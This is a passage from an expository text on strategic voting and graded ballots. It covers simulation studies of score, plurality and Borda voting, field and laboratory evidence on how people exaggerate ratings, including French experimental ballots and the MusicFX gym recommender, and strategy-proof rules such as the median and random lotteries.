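A burying voter's possible gain is the difference in utility between the first and second choices, weighted by how close the race between them looks. The possible loss comes from the last choice winning, weighted by its chance of beating both of the others. Suppose a voter values the candidates at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The voter thinks the favourite has a 70% chance of beating the second choice and an 80% chance of beating the last, and that the second choice has a 70% chance of beating the last. The gain is 0.24 and the loss 0.04, for a net benefit of 0.20. If the voter valued the second choice at only 0.3, the net benefit would be 0.32.

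Lehtinen's voters lie only if the net benefit of lying exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0, about 60% of voters lie. At 0.25, which he considers most realistic, 10% to 12% do, and at 0.5 fewer than 2% do. In the example, a voter with a threshold of 0.25 would bury a second choice worth 0.3 but not one worth 0.5.

Strategic voting made the best candidate win more often in every case except one, in which the threshold was 0 and the strength of voters' preferences was nearly unrelated to their rankings. The accuracy of the poll made little difference. Lying to promote a second choice helped in every setting, but lying to bury one helped only when some candidates were much better liked as second choices than others.

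### When the front-runners are arbitrary

Smith (2000), in *Range voting*, reaches the opposite conclusion about plurality. He measures Bayesian regret, the average amount by which the winner's total utility falls short of the best candidate's. Electing a candidate who is nearly as good as the best adds little regret, whereas Lehtinen's measure treats all failures to elect the best candidate alike.

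Smith simulated 31 ways of choosing a winner in 144 settings, with 5 to 200 voters, two to five candidates and six ways of drawing utilities. The utilities were random in some settings and in others depended on the voters' and candidates' positions on political issues. Score voting had the lowest regret in every setting, with both honest and strategic voters. The table gives his figures for 20 voters and five candidates with random utilities. In the first column, voters under score voting stretch their utilities to fill the scale but otherwise report them honestly.

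| Rule | Regret, honest voters | Regret, strategic voters |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 0.049 | 0.316 |
| Approval voting | 0.206 | 0.316 |
| Borda count | 0.131 | 0.702 |
| Instant runoff | 0.323 | 0.915 |
| Plurality | 0.486 | 0.915 |

Picking a winner at random gives a regret of 1.502. Strategic voting multiplies the regret of score voting by more than six, but that regret is still lower than that of plurality voting with honest voters. Score and approval voting have the same regret when voters are strategic, because strategic score voters give only the highest and lowest scores.

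Strategy nearly doubles the regret of plurality because Smith's simulated poll names two front-runners without using the utilities, and every voter believes it. Plurality voters then pick the better of the two, so the election is a majority vote between two arbitrary candidates. With five candidates, the best one is among those two only 40% of the time. In Smith's table, strategic plurality and a majority vote between a random pair both have a regret of 0.915. Smith also proves that several more elaborate rules, including instant runoff, elect the same candidate as plurality in large electorates if voters put one front-runner at the top and the other at the bottom.

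Score voters depend less on the poll. They give top marks to every candidate they like more than the average of the two front-runners, so a third candidate whom most people like can still win.

Lehtinen's poll measures real support with some error, while Smith's contains no real information. Voters in most elections are somewhere between the two. Smith's model has some basis in American local elections without polls, where he notes that voters can usually assume that the Republican and the Democrat are the front-runners. That assumption gives them little information about which candidates are best. Lehtinen's model is more plausible in a country with many polls and several competitive parties.

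Voters can also be wrong about the candidates. Smith tested this by adding a large random error to each voter's view of how much they would like each winner. With 200 voters and five candidates, regret was 3.49 for honest score voting, 3.72 for strategic score voting, 3.86 for honest plurality and 4.22 for strategic plurality, compared with 4.75 for a random winner. The rules rank in the same order as before, but the choice between them matters far less. Strategic voting raises regret under score voting by only 7%, because voters' honest ballots already poorly reflected what they would like.

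### Fifty-four rules and German opinion surveys

Both sets of simulations draw utilities from formulas. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, also use ratings that real people gave to politicians, mainly from the Politbarometer, a regular survey of German voters. They treated the ratings as utilities and made an election from every set of three politicians in 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008, for a total of 126,637 elections.

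Each of 54 rules was measured for efficiency and resistance. Efficiency is the share of elections in which the rule elects the candidate with the highest total utility when everyone votes sincerely. Resistance is the share in which no group of voters could change their ballots and elect someone they all prefer to the winner. This assumes that the group knows all the other ballots and that the other voters don't respond.

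| Rule | Efficiency | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting, raw ratings | 100% | 18% |
| Score voting, normalised ratings | 95.5% | 70% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% | 72% |
| Borda count | 95.4% | 62% |
| Plurality | 90.3% | 77% |
| Instant runoff | 94.5% | 98% |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise instant runoff | 95.2% | 98% |
| One randomly chosen voter decides | 51.8% | 100% |

Score voting with raw ratings is perfectly efficient by definition, because it adds up the same numbers that define the best candidate. It is also very easy to manipulate. Normalising the ratings, so that everyone uses the whole scale, raises resistance from 18% to 70%, which suggests that most successful manipulations of raw ratings involve voters who did not use the whole scale. Normalising also lowers efficiency by 4.5 points, because voters with strong feelings no longer have more influence.

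Adding a check for a Condorcet winner raises the resistance of normalised score voting to 81% and leaves its efficiency almost unchanged, at 95.2%. Green-Armytage and colleagues prefer combining the Condorcet check with instant runoff, because it is far more resistant and only slightly less efficient. They suggest that score voting may be best for close friends choosing a restaurant, who are likely to vote honestly.

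Green-Armytage and colleagues did not calculate how strategic voting affects efficiency. They expect that, other things being equal, rules that are more often open to manipulation will suffer more from it. Lehtinen's results suggest that this expectation can fail, because voters who manipulate may elect a better candidate. Green-Armytage and colleagues accept that plurality voters who switch to a compromise candidate may raise or lower total utility, but they expect burying under the Borda count to lower it.

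In the survey data, sincere plurality already elects the best politician in 90% of elections, so strategic voting could add at most 10 points. It could add far more in Lehtinen's most favourable setting, where sincere plurality succeeds only about a third of the time because he makes every candidate equally likely to be each voter's favourite. Green-Armytage and colleagues found that a similar assumption, the impartial culture model from the panel simulations, makes most rules almost always open to manipulation with 99 voters. Lehtinen acknowledges that his elections are tighter than most real ones.

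### Does strategic voting benefit voters?

*A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen, 2015) concludes from simulations that theorists are wrong to treat strategic voting as a defect. Lehtinen considers the best candidate to be the one with the highest total utility. Strategic voting elects that candidate more often than sincere voting does under all the common rules he has studied, so a rule that prevented it would usually serve voters worse. Gibbard's theorem shows that no reasonable rule can prevent strategic voting, but this does not threaten democracy if strategic voting helps elect the best candidate.

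Many theorists object that nobody can measure and compare the utilities of different people. Lehtinen replies that he doesn't need to measure them, because he assigns them in his simulation, and that he uses the same ones for every rule, so the comparison favours none of them. Strategic voting remained beneficial when he stretched some voters' scales and shrank others'. He would limit such differences, because the principle of one person, one vote implies that no voter's utility should count more than twice as much as another's.

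The argument doesn't carry over to score voting, because a sincere score ballot already contains the information that Lehtinen's strategic voters add to a plurality vote or a ranking. Lehtinen analyses an example by Kenneth Arrow in which two voters value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and a third values B at 1, A at 0.5 and C at 0. B has the higher total, 2.8 to 2.5. C has no chance, so strategic voters give their favourite a 1 and the other options a 0, and A wins by two points to one. Lehtinen concedes that strategic score voting may therefore reveal less about the strength of preferences than rules that ask only for a ranking. This is too strong as a general claim, because strategic score voters often give top marks to more than one option, and in Smith's simulations they still do much better than strategic voters under the Borda count.

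Counterbalancing also requires strategic voters on every side. If one candidate's supporters are sincere and the rest are not, the false votes may no longer cancel out. Lehtinen finds that the Borda count performs well in this case, since a voter can have reasons to raise a second choice in one election and lower it in another. Under many other rules the benefit shrinks or turns into a loss. He also reports that approval voting can perform poorly when some voters approve only their favourite and others don't. Voters may not maximise expected utility. Emery and Wilson, in *Iterated Regret Minimization in Voting Games*, study voters who want to limit how much they could regret their ballot and assume that others do the same. Under rules that award points by rank, these voters lean towards sincere ballots.

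Whether strategic voting is beneficial depends on what counts as a good result. In the Borda simulations, strategic voters elect the Condorcet winner less often than sincere voters do. Lehtinen answers that if the strength of preferences affects how people vote, it should also affect how theorists judge the winner. But people who think everyone's preferences should count equally can accept that preference strength influences voting without agreeing that it should decide elections.

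None of these three sets of simulations records the utility of the worst-off voter. That would have been informative in Smith's five-voter elections, but would have revealed little in Lehtinen's large electorates, where nearly every candidate has some voter who values them at almost 0. Lehtinen does discuss a related example in which three voters all value Y at 0.5, while one values X at 2 and the other two value X at 0. X has the higher total, but he expects many people to prefer Y, because X leaves two voters with their worst outcome. His solution is to keep voters' scales similar.

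This solves the example but not the underlying conflict. Suppose two voters value X at 1, Y at 0.4 and Z at 0, and a third values Y at 1 and the other two at 0. Even though all three use the same scale, X has the higher total (2 to 1.8) and Y has the higher minimum (0.4 to 0). Counterbalancing favours the candidate with more total support, so it does not protect the third voter.

Lehtinen's simulations also treat each election as a separate event. Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that when plurality voters habitually abandon candidates who seem unable to win, new parties find it very hard to challenge the two largest ones. Strategic voting can then improve the choice among existing candidates while keeping out better ones, and established politicians have less reason to perform well.

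## What people do with graded ballots

Simulated voters follow whatever strategy the programmer gives them, so to learn how often real people exaggerate, researchers have to watch them use graded ballots. Some of the earliest observations come from a company gym where people used these ballots to choose the music.

### Least misery

The gym used a group recommender, which is software that picks music, films or trips for several people at once. Designers of such software have mostly borrowed their methods for combining members' ratings from social choice theory. A popular method, "least misery", applies the Rawlsian rule to star ratings by giving each item the lowest rating it gets from any member. An opinion article, *Widening the Role of Group Recommender Systems with CAJO* (2025), illustrates its appeal with the example of a vegetarian in a group that likes meat.

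*In Pursuit of Satisfaction and the Prevention of Embarrassment* (Masthoff and Gatt, 2006) gives an example in which John, Adam and Mary rate ten items from 1 to 10 and have time for six. Averaging the ratings, multiplying them and least misery all choose D, E, F, H and J, but differ on the sixth item. The table leaves out C, which none of the three rules would choose.

| | A | B | G | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
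| John | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Adam | 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Mary | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Lowest | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Product | 100 | 180 | 180 | 210 |

Averaging adds A, which Adam strongly dislikes. Least misery adds G, which nobody likes much, and multiplying adds I. In an earlier experiment, multiplying did best at satisfying every member of the group. When the scale starts at 1, multiplying also makes exaggeration risky for an uninformed user who already uses the whole scale.

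Least misery is easier to exploit. John much prefers option I to option G, and he can get it by giving both G and B a 1. Option I then takes sixth place with a lowest rating of 3. John gains four points and Mary gains two, while Adam loses three and sits through something he dislikes.

### One "hate" changes the music

The gym's system, MusicFX, asked each user to rate 91 genres on a five-point scale from "I hate this music" to "I love this music". Users signed in by swiping their security badges, and MusicFX chose a channel to suit those present, with some randomness for variety. Jameson (2004) reports in *More Than the Sum of Its Members* that an early version excluded every genre that anybody present hated. Some users who disliked the current music changed their rating of it to "hate", which forced an immediate change of channel.

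These users had discovered the blocking grade on their own. They didn't need a poll, because they could hear which genre had won, and a single "hate" removed it regardless of the other ratings. They couldn't choose the replacement, so a user who blocked a tolerable genre might get a worse one. But *The Visual Decision Maker* (2016) notes that users could update their ratings at any time. They could therefore block the replacement too.

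Everyone is worse off if this habit spreads. Suppose each person in the gym hates 10 of the 91 genres, chosen at random. With 20 people present, an average of about nine genres are hated by nobody. With 40 people, the average is less than one. The Rawlsian rule breaks down in large electorates for the same reason.

Jameson doesn't say how many users did this, or how the others felt about it. Later systems haven't added much evidence. According to *Widening the Role of Group Recommender Systems with CAJO*, nobody has put a group recommender into large-scale use, and datasets almost never record what real groups chose. Some systems don't ask for ratings. Flytrap, for example, learned people's tastes from the music they played on their own computers, so anyone who wanted to mislead it would have had to change what they listened to.

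### Friends who play down their differences

Jameson's prototype, the Travel Decision Forum, helps people who are planning a holiday together but can't meet. Each member rates features such as tennis courts or a sauna, from "don't want it" to "want it", and can look at the other members' ratings while doing so. The system then proposes a joint set of ratings for the group to accept or reject.

Jameson saw that this could invite exaggeration. In his example, Claudia doesn't care about a sauna, but Ritchie and Tina want one. If Claudia rates it honestly, the group may choose a hotel that has a sauna but lacks something she wants. She therefore has a reason to mark the sauna as strongly unwanted. On a scale from −2 to 2, if Ritchie gives the sauna 1 and Tina gives it 2, Claudia would lower the average from 1 to 0.33 by giving it −2 instead of 0.

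To see whether people would do this, Jameson's team had 22 technically oriented students fill in a form about hotels, once on their own and once while seeing the ratings of a hypothetical companion. Very few showed any inclination to exaggerate, and the students didn't suspect their friends of it either. Most said they would worry about it in a group whose members knew and trusted each other less. Fourteen preferred to see the other person's ratings first, five didn't mind either way, and three preferred not to because they didn't want to be "biased" or "distracted".

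The students tended to move their ratings towards the companion's, explaining that they wanted to avoid unnecessary disagreement. This is also insincere voting, and Jameson calls it strategic when the person's real preference hasn't changed. Someone who hardly cares between two ratings gives up little by copying a friend's, and the group agrees sooner. Most theories of manipulation assume that voters use knowledge of other people's ballots to get the result they want, but these students used it to reach agreement. The holiday was imaginary, though, so they had nothing to lose by agreeing.

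For groups with less trust, Jameson replaces the average with the median. With three members, the joint rating for each feature is the second highest, and nobody can move it closer to their own honest rating by exaggerating. In the example, it stays at 1 however low a rating Claudia writes. But this protection applies to each feature separately, and Claudia's real concern is what the sauna might displace. If Ritchie had rated the sauna −1, Claudia's honest 0 would be the median, and she could lower it to −1 by writing −2.

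The median also lacks the protection that least misery gives the least satisfied member. In Jameson's illustration, the group's joint rating for a "beauty farm" does not reflect Ritchie's strong objection. His team also tried having a computer design the best manipulation-proof rule for the situation. Without extra constraints, some of the resulting rules produced a joint rating higher or lower than any member had asked for.

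### Middle grades in French polling stations

*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports a French experiment with score voting, which the researchers call evaluative voting. On the day of the first round of the 2012 presidential election, they invited people leaving five polling stations to vote again on experimental ballots. Of 4,319 voters, 2,340 agreed. Each cast an approval ballot and a graded ballot whose scale depended on the city: 0 to 2 in Saint-Etienne, −1 to 1 in Louvigny and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg.

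If strategic voters in a large electorate give only top and bottom grades, most of these voters were not strategic. On the scale from 0 to 2, 22% of all grades were 1 and only 17% were 2. On the scale from 0 to 20, 42% of the grades were 0, only 3% were 20, and the other 55% were in between. The in-between share is even higher among the grades voters actually gave, because the researchers counted blanks as 0.

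About two thirds of the grades on the 0-to-20 scale were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. French schools also mark out of 20, with 10 as the usual pass, and voters seem to have graded candidates the same way. Voters also made more mistakes on this scale. About 9% of voters in Strasbourg, where it was used, gave a candidate they had not approved a higher grade than one they had, compared with fewer than 4% in the other two cities. Baujard and colleagues suggest that nine grades would suit most voters better than 21.

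The team repeated the experiment at the 2017 presidential election and improved the design by assigning scales to voters at random within each place, so that differences between cities could not explain differences between scales. In *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) counted how many voters in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, a town in Normandy, used only the ends of the scale. Eleven candidates stood, five of whom the researchers considered serious contenders.

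| | Scale 0 to 3 | Scale 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 350 | 311 |
| Only top and bottom grades, all candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Only top and bottom grades, five main candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Ballots that used the whole range | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The second row of percentages is the fairer test because a grade for a candidate who cannot win has no effect. Even a strategic voter may as well grade the other six honestly.

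Neither row measures strategic voting directly, because a sincere ballot can look strategic. A strategist would use only the top and bottom grades on either scale. A sincere voter with utilities of 1, 0.85, 0.15 and 0 would do the same on the shorter scale, rounding to 3, 3, 0 and 0, but would write 5, 4, 1 and 0 on the longer one. Because the scales were assigned at random, the drop from 18% to 8.7% on the longer scale suggests that about half of the apparent strategists on the shorter scale were sincere voters whose grades had been rounded to its ends. The share of voters who graded the main candidates purely strategically was therefore probably no more than about 9%.

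The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the theory. On the longer scale, 35% of voters didn't use the whole range, almost always because they gave nobody a 5. No belief about the other voters can justify this, because raising a favourite from 3 to 5 and leaving the other grades alone can change the winner only to the favourite. In a large electorate, a voter who shrinks every grade proportionally so that the highest is 3 has 60% of the influence of one who uses the full scale.

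These voters may have been sincere in a different sense from the one used here, where each person's best option counts as 1. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon suggest that voters may instead compare the candidates with an imaginary ideal one, so someone who finds them all mediocre gives nobody full marks. These voters would be using the wider of the two scales that Peitler and Schlag compare. Sylvain Spinelli, who leads a French association that campaigns for score voting, describes such ballots as "abstaining just a bit". He also thinks some voters confuse voting with marking schoolwork, where a teacher has no reason to use only the extremes.

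The approval ballots provide another check, because a strategic voter with fixed beliefs would give full marks to any candidate they approved. Among the voters who approved Emmanuel Macron, 44% gave him a middle grade on the scale from 0 to 3, and 73% did so on the scale from 0 to 5. By contrast, on each scale, 93% of the voters who disapproved of Marine Le Pen gave her a 0. A strategic voter would give a dangerous rival a 0, but so would an honest voter who detested her, and the ballots aren't enough to tell them apart.

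People may also vote differently when the result counts. The experimental ballots elected nobody, although the researchers asked participants to treat them as real votes. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon expect more strategic voting if a country adopted the system, because parties and the media would explain how to do it. That seems right, so the figures, which come from voters new to the system, are limited evidence of how people would use score voting in practice.

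### The scale changes the result

The French voters treated the scales −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 differently, although for a strategic voter only the labels differ. The table shows where seven of the ten candidates finished in 2012, after the researchers weighted the ballots to match the national vote.

| | Approval | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
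| Nicolas Sarkozy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| François Bayrou | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Marine Le Pen | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Eva Joly | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Philippe Poutou | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Hollande won on every scale, but Le Pen fell from fifth to eighth when the scale included a negative grade. Three minor candidates overtook her, although each received fewer top grades than she did. When the scores are converted to a common scale, the score of the last-placed candidate, Jacques Cheminade, rose from 13% of Hollande's to 45%.

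Much of this came from the researchers counting blanks as 0, which is the worst grade on one scale but the middle grade on the scale from −1 to 1. Little-known candidates therefore gained automatically on the second scale. But that cannot explain why the share of voters who gave Joly the top grade rose from 8% to 20%. The top grade is the only positive one on that scale, and voters seem to have used it to show any support at all.

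In 2017, the researchers counted a blank as the lowest grade on every scale and told the voters so. Among about 1,000 voters in Strasbourg, including a negative grade still significantly raised the scores of all six minor candidates on the three-point scale, and of five of the six on the four-point scale. Cheminade's average on the three-point scale rose from 0.14 to 0.37, after adding 1 to the negative scale to make the two comparable, while Le Pen's hardly changed, from 0.15 to 0.18. Voters were reluctant to give a negative grade to candidates they barely knew, but not to Le Pen.

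The leader also changed with the scale in these raw ballots. Mélenchon led on the scale from 0 to 2 and Benoît Hamon on the scale from −1 to 1. Different people cast the two sets of ballots, about 250 per set, so chance may explain the switch.

Grading an obscure candidate generously does an individual voter no harm as long as the candidate can't win, but if enough voters do it, the candidate can win. Baujard and colleagues see this as an extreme possibility, since the minor candidates of 2012 remained far behind. An organiser can still avoid the risk by starting the scale at 0. The risk would never show up in models of strategic voting, because labels don't matter in them.

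The scale's effect on how people grade may depend on having real candidates. Voters in the 2012 trial used the different scales in different ways, but according to *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting*, people in a laboratory used them similarly when their preferences came from the money they would earn.

### Seven votes for seven seats in Zurich

A real election is a better test of strategy. The Swiss canton of Zurich elects its seven-member government with something close to approval voting. Each voter may vote for up to seven candidates, and the seven with the most votes normally win. The 2011 election had nine registered candidates. Lachat, Laslier and Van der Straeten (2015), in *Strategic Voting under Committee Approval*, compared the ballots that 502 people reported casting with the ones strategic voters would have cast.

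Their theory extends Laslier's leader rule from one winner to seven. A voter's ballot matters only if it replaces an expected winner with an expected loser, and the most likely swap is between the last expected winner and the first expected loser. In 2011 these were Martin Graf, who came seventh, and Hans Hollenstein, who came eighth, 2,328 votes behind. A strategic voter compares each expected winner with Hollenstein and each expected loser with Graf, and approves the candidates she prefers to that rival. If this would take more than seven votes, she gives priority to the closest races.

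The survey measured people's preferences by asking them to rate each candidate from 0 to 10. Of the 4,518 decisions to vote for a candidate or not, 69% matched the theory, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Only 6.5% of the ballots matched on all nine candidates, though coin tosses would have produced just 0.2%. Nearly half of the ballots matched on at least seven candidates, compared with 9% for coin tosses.

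The ballots were thus far from random, but this is weak evidence that voters were strategic. In 90% of cases, the strategic ballot was also sincere in the loose sense used for approval voting, meaning that it never approved one candidate while leaving out a better one. A voter who approved the candidates they liked would often have cast the same ballot. Lachat and colleagues attribute this overlap to the unusual election, in which seven of nine candidates won. An election with many losers would make it easier to tell strategic voters from those who approve the candidates they like.

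The mismatches don't look like errors a careful strategist would make. The theory predicts that 12% of voters would use all seven votes, but 23% did. Only 36% of the voters who should have supported Maja Ingold, who finished far behind in last place, did so. The others may have thought a vote for her would be wasted, but under this system it has no downside unless the voter has run out of votes.

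The survey also didn't record what voters expected, so the study assumed that on average they foresaw the actual result. Yet a poll two weeks before the election put Markus Kägi, of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, in eighth place instead of the centrist Hollenstein. A left-wing voter who believed the poll should have approved nearly every expected winner to keep Kägi out, while one who expected the actual result should have approved only those they preferred to Hollenstein. Some of the 31% of decisions that didn't fit may therefore have been sound strategy based on a different forecast.

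### Paid voters in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, researchers know everyone's preferences because participants are paid according to which option wins. *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* finds that participants voted much as rational-choice theory predicts in one-round and approval elections. The theory predicted votes poorly in two-round elections, where voters have to think ahead. The paper concludes that people vote strategically if the calculation is easy enough, and otherwise follow rules of thumb or vote sincerely.

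Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compares plurality, approval voting and the Borda count using a "level-k" model, in which a level-0 voter doesn't think about the others, a level-1 voter gives the best response to level-0 voters, and so on. Participants gave best responses and voted sincerely most often under plurality, where a sincere vote is often the best one available. They did each least often under the Borda count, where they departed from sincere ballots but not in the ways that would have helped them.

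Neural networks easily learned to manipulate the Borda count, but Bassi's participants had more trouble, which qualifies the rule's reputation as easy to manipulate. An insincere ballot that fails to get the voter the outcome they wanted can still change the winner, so counting only successful manipulations understates how much insincere voting affects results.

Information affects how much people manipulate, as the earlier sections suggest. Kube and Puppe, in *(When and How) Do Voters Try to Manipulate?*, found surprisingly little manipulation in Borda elections, even by participants who knew more than the others about everybody's preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when participants also learned how the others had voted. Knowing others' preferences is much less useful than knowing their ballots, because they may be voting strategically too. Kube and Puppe also found that concern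 for fairness played a negligible part in holding people back.

A poll may not show voters how others will vote. In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Way Elections*, participants' votes generally didn't match their earlier poll answers. The simulations and the results on safe manipulation mostly assumed that polls report sincere preferences. If people change their minds after a poll, or answer it strategically, a ballot that looked safe may backfire. In the three-way election experiments, the option that would lose to each of the others one on one occasionally won under plurality, approval and the Borda count, with or without polls.

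The choice of ballot matters even when voters strategize imperfectly. *Voting for Compromises* reports three experiments with 5,820 people in small, medium-sized and large electorates. Under plurality and rank-order systems, groups could often end up with options that served only some voters' interests. Approval voting and the Borda count favoured options that were fairer or gave the group more in total. These two methods differed when the option with the larger total also benefited a majority. This is the same conflict between the total and the worst-off that separates score voting from the Rawlsian rule.

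## Rules under which honesty pays, and what they cost

Many participants in these experiments passed up chances to gain from a false ballot, but an organiser who relies on this takes a risk. Under a strategy-proof rule, no voter can ever gain by casting an insincere ballot. Gibbard's theorem shows that with three or more options, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof if voters may have any preferences and the rule does not use chance. An organiser who wants honest ballots must therefore restrict the range of preferences, use chance, or accept a rule that encourages honesty only among voters who know little about each other.

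### Choosing a point on a line

Suppose three colleagues share an office with one thermostat. Their ideal settings, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and each is worse off the further the setting is from their ideal. The best setting by Rawlsian welfare is the one that makes the largest of the three distances as small as possible. This is 0.4, the midpoint between the lowest and highest ideals, which leaves nobody more than 0.2 away.

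The colleague who wants 0.6 can get it by reporting 1. The one who wants 0.2 can respond by reporting 0, which brings the midpoint to 0.5. Neither can do better after that, and the largest distance has grown to 0.3.

The median of the three ideals is also 0.5, and choosing the median is strategy-proof. The colleague at 0.2 can move it only by reporting more than 0.5, which moves it further from 0.2. The median also gives the smallest sum of distances, so a group that cares only about the sum loses nothing by choosing it. A Rawlsian group does lose something, because the largest distance is 0.3, the same as after the manipulation.

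The two results match here by coincidence. When some ideals are below 0.5 and others above it, manipulation always moves the midpoint to 0.5, because anyone who wants more can keep it at 0.5 or higher by reporting 1, and anyone who wants less can keep it at 0.5 or lower by reporting 0. Either rule can then be the worse one for the worst-off person.

| Ideal settings | Largest distance, sincere midpoint | Manipulated midpoint | Median |
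|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the median's largest distance is twice the smallest possible, which is the worst it can do. The best setting leaves a largest distance of half the gap between the two extreme ideals, and the median, which always lies between those ideals, leaves at most the whole gap. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, prove that no deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee less than double the minimum.

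The proof needs only two people, with ideals of 0 and 1. Suppose the rule chooses 0.5. If the second person's ideal were 0.5 instead of 1, the best setting would be 0.25, and a rule that keeps the worst-off person's distance from their ideal below double the minimum would have to choose something strictly between 0 and 0.5. But the second person could then report 1 and get exactly 0.5. The same argument works for any other setting the rule might choose.

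Choosing by lottery lowers the guarantee to one and a half times the best. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery picks the lowest reported ideal with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. If the colleague at 0.6 reports 0.8, the highest point moves 0.2 away from their ideal, which adds 0.05 to their expected distance from the outcome. The midpoint moves 0.1 closer, which subtracts 0.05, so the lie doesn't help them. A lie large enough to push the midpoint past 0.6 leaves them worse off.

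In the office, this lottery gives an expected largest distance of 0.3, no better than the median, when we measure whoever is worst off after the draw. Before the draw, the three colleagues expect distances of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.2. The largest of these equals the largest distance under the sincere midpoint, and this holds for any set of ideals. For a Rawlsian, the lottery is therefore as good as the sincere midpoint if fairness is about people's prospects, but up to 50% worse if it is about how things turn out.

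Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that the midpoint becomes strategy-proof if each person pays an amount equal to the distance by which their report moves it. Someone who moves the midpoint 0.1 closer to their own position then pays 0.1, which cancels the gain. However, offices and electorates rarely want to charge voters for their reports.

### Taking the average

Groups that set a number often use the average of their members' reports, so every report counts. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, point out that some tax systems work this way. Spanish taxpayers may direct a small part of their income tax to the Catholic church or other organisations, and the final split is an average of their choices, weighted by the tax each pays.

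Renault and Trannoy show that in equilibrium everyone whose ideal is above the result reports 1 and everyone whose ideal is below it reports 0. In the office example, the sincere average is 0.43, while the strategic reports are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the result is 0.5. French firms seem to behave in much the same way with a training tax. They may divide it among schools, but most firms, especially small ones, give it all to one. In a laboratory experiment that Renault and Trannoy cite, participants exaggerated less, and the results fell between the sincere average and the strategic one.

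In a large electorate of equally weighted voters, strategic voting produces the number y for which a share y of voters have ideals above y. If 71% of voters want 0.71 and the rest want 0, honest votes would average 0.5, but the larger group all report 1 and get 0.71. This is the worst case, so strategy never moves the result by more than about 0.21.

The median has no strategic bias, but it can be much further from the average opinion than the average vote is. If 51% want 0 and 49% want 1, the median is 0, while the average opinion and the average vote are both 0.49. The average vote is also much better by the Rawlsian standard, because the largest distance between the result and any voter's ideal is 0.51 instead of 1. Renault and Trannoy find that the strategic average stays within a narrower range than the median when the average opinion is between 1/4 and 3/4. Outside that range, people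 with moderate views have much more room to exaggerate than people near the end of the scale. The median can still be closer to the average opinion when that opinion is between 1/4 and 3/4. If 60% have ideals spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and the other 40% want exactly 0.4, the average opinion is 0.28, the median 0.33 and the strategic average 0.4.

Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *The Price of Anarchy in Spatial Social Choice*, measure the damage as a ratio of costs and allow positions on several issues at once. With three or more voters, any point is an equilibrium under the median if everyone reports it, since no single voter can then move the median. Counting every equilibrium would therefore make the measure uninformative about the median, so they count only those in which a smaller lie would leave the liar worse off.

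With an even number of voters, a group can define the median as the point halfway between the two middle reports, but voters can then manipulate it. If the ideals are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the voter at 0.6 can report 0.8 and get 0.6 instead of 0.5. This lie doesn't make the group worse off in total, because every point between 0.4 and 0.6 has the same sum of distances to the ideals. Bailey and Tovey prove that the price of anarchy is exactly 1 whenever the possible outcomes form a box, meaning that the range for each issue doesn't depend on what the group decides on the others. Their result doesn't cover a fixed budget for three projects, because the shares must add up. For some triangular sets of outcomes, the price of anarchy is infinite, because voters pulling left and right can jointly push the result upwards to a point that none of them wants.

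When costs are squared distances, the price of the average on a box is between n and 2n for n voters. The ratio is large mainly when nearly everyone agrees, so the gap from Renault and Trannoy's limit of 0.21 is less serious than it sounds. Suppose 99 of 100 voters want 0 and one wants 0.01. If that voter reports 1, the average rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The cost rises a hundredfold, though the change in the average is too small to notice.

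### Letting chance decide between separate options

The options A, B, C and D of the running example do not fit on a line. C and D would have to be at the ends, because each is somebody's last choice. Voter 2, whose favourite is C, prefers B to A, so B would have to be closer to C than A is. Voter 3, whose favourite is D, also prefers B to A, so B would have to be closer to D than A is, but B cannot be closer to both ends. The median therefore cannot guarantee honesty here, and the remaining way to guarantee it is to use chance.

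Gibbard's paper on voting with chance describes every strategy-proof lottery for ranked ballots. Each is a mixture of lotteries that depend on only one voter's ballot and lotteries that can elect only one of two fixed options. When only one voter's ballot counts, honesty is best for that voter if higher places on the ballot never get a lower chance of winning. In a majority vote between two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. The table applies four such lotteries to the original profile.

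| Rule | A | B | C | D | Expected sum | Expected lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any option at random | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.43 | 0.20 |
| Random voter's favourite | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| One of a random voter's top two | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1.55 | 0.30 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.35 |
| Score voting, sincere ballots | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.50 |

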